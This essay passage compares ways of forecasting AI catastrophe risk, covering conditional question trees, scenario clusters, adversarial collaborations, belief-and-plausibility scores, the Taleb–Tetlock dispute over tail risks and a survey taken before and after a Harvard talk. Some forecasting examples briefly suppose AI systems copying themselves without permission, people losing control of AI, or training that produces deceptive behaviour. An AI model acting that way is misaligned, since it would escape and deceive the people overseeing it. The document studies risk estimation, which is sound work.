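Seven superforecasters later estimated the risk under every combination of four alarming events, including the second-to-last in the table and a disaster in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively. If all four happened, their average estimate, which was 0.94% by then, would rise by a factor of 10.7 to about 10%, still below the experts' estimate before any of the events had happened. Conditional trees let a forecaster use both methods, with a base rate at the root and the steps of a pathway at the branches, but in this study they mainly showed how far apart the two sides would remain.

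The exercise may also change forecasters' minds. The superforecasters' average rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024 because two of them raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and one from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two were responding to AI news in the meantime or to thinking through the combinations.

The team also found that people are poor at predicting what will change someone else's mind. To save the experts' time in the first round, five colleagues who knew their views well chose questions for them. For the questions about 2030, the colleagues' choices had a strong negative correlation with what the experts found informative. A question the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list ranked second for informativeness.

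The method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and suggest that language models could help with the rest. Some of the questions are now public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten that opened in August 2024. The first serious test will come when the 2030 questions resolve and the organisers can see whether people update as they said they would.

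### Scenarios and clusters of questions

Scenario planners describe several possible futures in detail so that an organisation can prepare for each, but they usually don't say how likely each one is. Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020) proposes combining this practice with probabilistic forecasting. The hope, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), is that rare events would surprise governments less often and governments could still decide which preparations should come first.

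Scoblic, Tetlock and Mellers have pointed out that a question specific enough to score is usually too narrow to be the question that matters. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains Tetlock's remedy. Forecasters answer a cluster of short-term questions, each of which will have a clear answer, and together their answers make one account of the future more or less plausible.

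One team might write a scenario in which people gradually lose control of AI, and another might write one in which AI remains an ordinary tool. Each team would say what its scenario implies about, for example, how much money AI agents manage by 2028, how many companies report that a system copied itself without permission, and whether regulators can still inspect the largest models. Forecasters would then estimate the answers using base rates and trends, and the outcomes would later show which scenario was more accurate.

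This combines the two methods, because causal reasoning chooses the questions and the outside view helps to answer them. But the step from the cluster to the catastrophe still depends entirely on the scenario, which might be right about every event up to 2030 and wrong about what comes afterwards. The answers in a cluster also tend to have common causes, so ten correct predictions can be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. Similarly, the four AI results that surprised the 2022 tournament's forecasters were closer to one surprise than to four.

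The tournaments show that people can answer the individual questions well, but not that clusters of questions lead people to the right view of the larger question. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in 2023 where professional forecasters and subject experts used both techniques to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. The workshop showed that a small group can carry out the procedure quickly, but testing its accuracy would take years and require a comparison group.

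### Joint experiments, with and without AI

In most adversarial collaborations, the two sides design an experiment to settle their disagreement. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or no group in particular hold political beliefs most rigidly. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used and removed any that a member thought flawed. The only one left was how much people change their beliefs in response to evidence. In two studies with 6,181 participants, the differences between political groups on this measure were very small.

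The procedure worked because the two sides could agree on a measurement and then take it. It still left room for dispute because the team had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter.

Language models can do some of the preparation. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about whether the error grows when the people in the picture are also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted and organised the two camps' competing claims and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, which showed that the error does grow. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

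Mellers and colleagues did not run a comparison collaboration without AI, so their study can't show that the models made a difference. Their participants converged after seeing new data on a question that data could answer, which was not possible in the 2023 debate about AI risk. The two sides of that debate could still use the format to test single steps in a causal pathway, such as whether a given kind of training produces deceptive behaviour. If they stated their predictions beforehand, the result would be evidence about how much weight to give base rates and causal arguments.

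Mellers and colleagues also see the AI tool as an impartial observer that can make the process seem fairer. It may not have that advantage in a dispute about whether people can trust AI systems, because the worried side might object to an AI organising the debate.

### Separate scores for and against

All these formats ask people for probabilities. Lohn (2026) argues in the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides whether a forecaster thinks a disaster is unlikely or knows little about it. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You can be 1/6 certain of rolling a star, because you know of only one. A star is 4/6 plausible, because you know of only two faces that lack one. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

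In Lohn's format, each expert divides 100% among the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), the strength of the evidence that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is 1 − *N*, the share that the evidence has not ruled out. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

He applies this to the two groups in the 2023 debate, whose starting estimates were 0.1% and 25%. The skeptics might hold *C* = 0.05%, *N* = 49.95% and *I* = 50%. The concerned group might hold *C* = 0.05%, *N* = 0.15% and *I* = 99.8%. These values produce the groups' starting estimates, even though both groups have the same belief in catastrophe. In that case, they would be disagreeing about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown.

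This is only a possibility, since nobody asked the groups for these numbers. It also depends on a formula that ignores *I*. A skeptic who admitted to being 50% ignorant, and split that ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, would put the risk at about 25%, not 0.1%. People who say 0.1% presumably think they have strong evidence against catastrophe. Lohn himself expects that in practice the concerned group would report a high *C*, partly because of what happened to less intelligent species, and the skeptics would report a high *N*, because large changes tend to be slow.

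Combining the scores is also difficult. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The combined forecast depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent, and on the rule used to handle contradictions between the experts.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
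| Evidence against, with Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, with Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 3%, their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, and the remaining 29% is contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn concedes that no rule is always best, that some results are paradoxical, and that people may be worse at giving these scores than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more.

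The format deliberately separates the methods. A forecaster who trusts the pathway argument can record it under *C*, and one who trusts precedent can record it under *N*, without saying how the two trade off. This helps if the aim is to learn what people think they know, but a government choosing between two dangers still has to decide how much weight to give each score. Lohn had not yet seen anyone use the scores on AI risk, so there are no results to judge.

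### Whether a single probability is the right answer

Nassim Taleb, whose work with Pasquale Cirillo supplied one of the curves for pandemic risk, objects to forecasting rare disasters with single numbers. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that pandemic deaths have such a fat tail that the average of past cases never settles down. They accept that forecasters can estimate the chance that deaths will pass some threshold, but call that chance useless for managing risk because it leaves out how bad things might get beyond the threshold. They dismiss the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks as the "superforecasting" masquerade. They want governments to study the shape of the tail, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme seas instead of average ones. For dangers that spread and multiply, they would require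 evidence of no harm before doing without precautions.

Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to measure tail risks. Their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts answer questions that would be settled quickly, such as whether a government would fall that year. They also argued that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo admit that some claims of risk are frivolous, but Tetlock and colleagues argued that nobody can reject those claims without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They gave the example of a president who learns in the autumn of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%, and who might have acted on the warning if the briefers had a record of accuracy.

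They also describe how better forecasters could help whoever sets the alarm. With illustrative numbers based on tournament results, an alarm that catches half of real threats would also go off for 16% of harmless events if superforecasters ran it and 31% if ordinary forecasters did. If the alarm had to catch 99% of threats, those figures would rise to 90% and 96%. This second comparison supports Taleb's side more than Tetlock's, because superforecasters offer little advantage to anyone who insists on missing almost no threats.

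Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. Let *K* be a threshold, such as 10 million deaths, and *P*<sub>*x*</sub> the chance that deaths exceed *x*. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

*K* × *P*<sub>*K*</sub> + ∫ *P*<sub>*x*</sub> d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

A threshold forecast gives only the first term. Suppose forecasters agree on a 5% chance that a pandemic kills more than 10 million people, so the first term is 500,000 deaths. If the tail follows a power law with an *α* of 2, the second term is also about 500,000 and the total is 1 million. If *α* is 0.62, as Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, the total is about 16 million, even with the toll capped at 8 billion. Forecasters who agree on the probability can therefore differ by a factor of 16 in the losses they expect. Small errors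 in probability also lead to large errors in size. With an *α* of 0.62, an event half as likely is about three times as large.

Taleb and colleagues also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a decision. Part of the exchange was less useful. Tetlock's side had challenged Taleb to publish the returns on his strategies for insuring investors against crashes. Taleb's side answered that one track record proves nothing, and asked why superforecasters weren't rich. The two sides also disagreed about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013. Tetlock says it described their approaches as complementary, and Taleb says it argued the opposite.

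Taleb's formula is correct, and it is a serious objection to questions such as whether a pandemic will kill more than a tenth of humanity. It is a weak objection to questions about extinction. No death toll can exceed the number of people alive, so the formula's second term is zero and the probability is the main thing left to estimate. Skeptical and worried forecasters also differ most on extinction questions.

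Asking forecasters about more than one threshold gives part of the full distribution that Taleb wants. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction was one-ninth as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity, and experts thought it was about a third as likely. These ratios give some indication of how fast each group thinks the probability falls as the death toll rises. Tetlock and colleagues agree that questions about the size of disasters call for full distributions, and for scoring rules that heavily penalize forecasters for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

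Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives the critics some support. In a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes, the errors appeared to have very fat tails, and averages drawn from such distributions may never converge, even as more forecasts are added. This is a problem for averaging forecasts of quantities, such as deaths. An average of probabilities can still be wrong, but it doesn't have this problem because probabilities lie between 0 and 100%.

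Under Taleb's rule, the two forecasters in the opening example would argue about whether AI belongs among the dangers that spread and multiply, instead of about 0.4% and 21%. Epidemics and wars have a long record of spreading and multiplying. AI has no such record, so the case for including it would have to come from the pathway argument, and the forecaster who gives that argument a weight of 1% would not accept that case.

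### Putting the argument to an audience

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how arguments about AI risk affect a general audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

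About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

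| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event produced the differences between them. Only two experts changed their estimates, so the fall in the last row could easily be chance. The small effect on people who knew the subject well would be expected if they had already taken the arguments into account, and it fits the small changes in the 2023 debate. It isn't evidence that the arguments are good or bad.

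The newcomers' shift is also hard to interpret. They may have learned something important, or they may have responded to a vivid description of one outcome, as people did in Tversky and Koehler's experiments when the researchers unpacked a hypothesis into specific cases. Their confidence rose too, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Attendees had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, their median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question without the assumption about companies. The speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Nobody surveyed the audience again later.

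In this format, a speaker presents the causal pathway, a moderator raises objections, and audience members choose a number without having to state a base rate or say how much weight they give the argument. The format can show which people an argument persuades, but it doesn't combine the methods or show where the disagreement between them lies. Kestin and Soares could learn more by inviting a skeptic to address a similar audience with the same survey, and by surveying both audiences again some months later.
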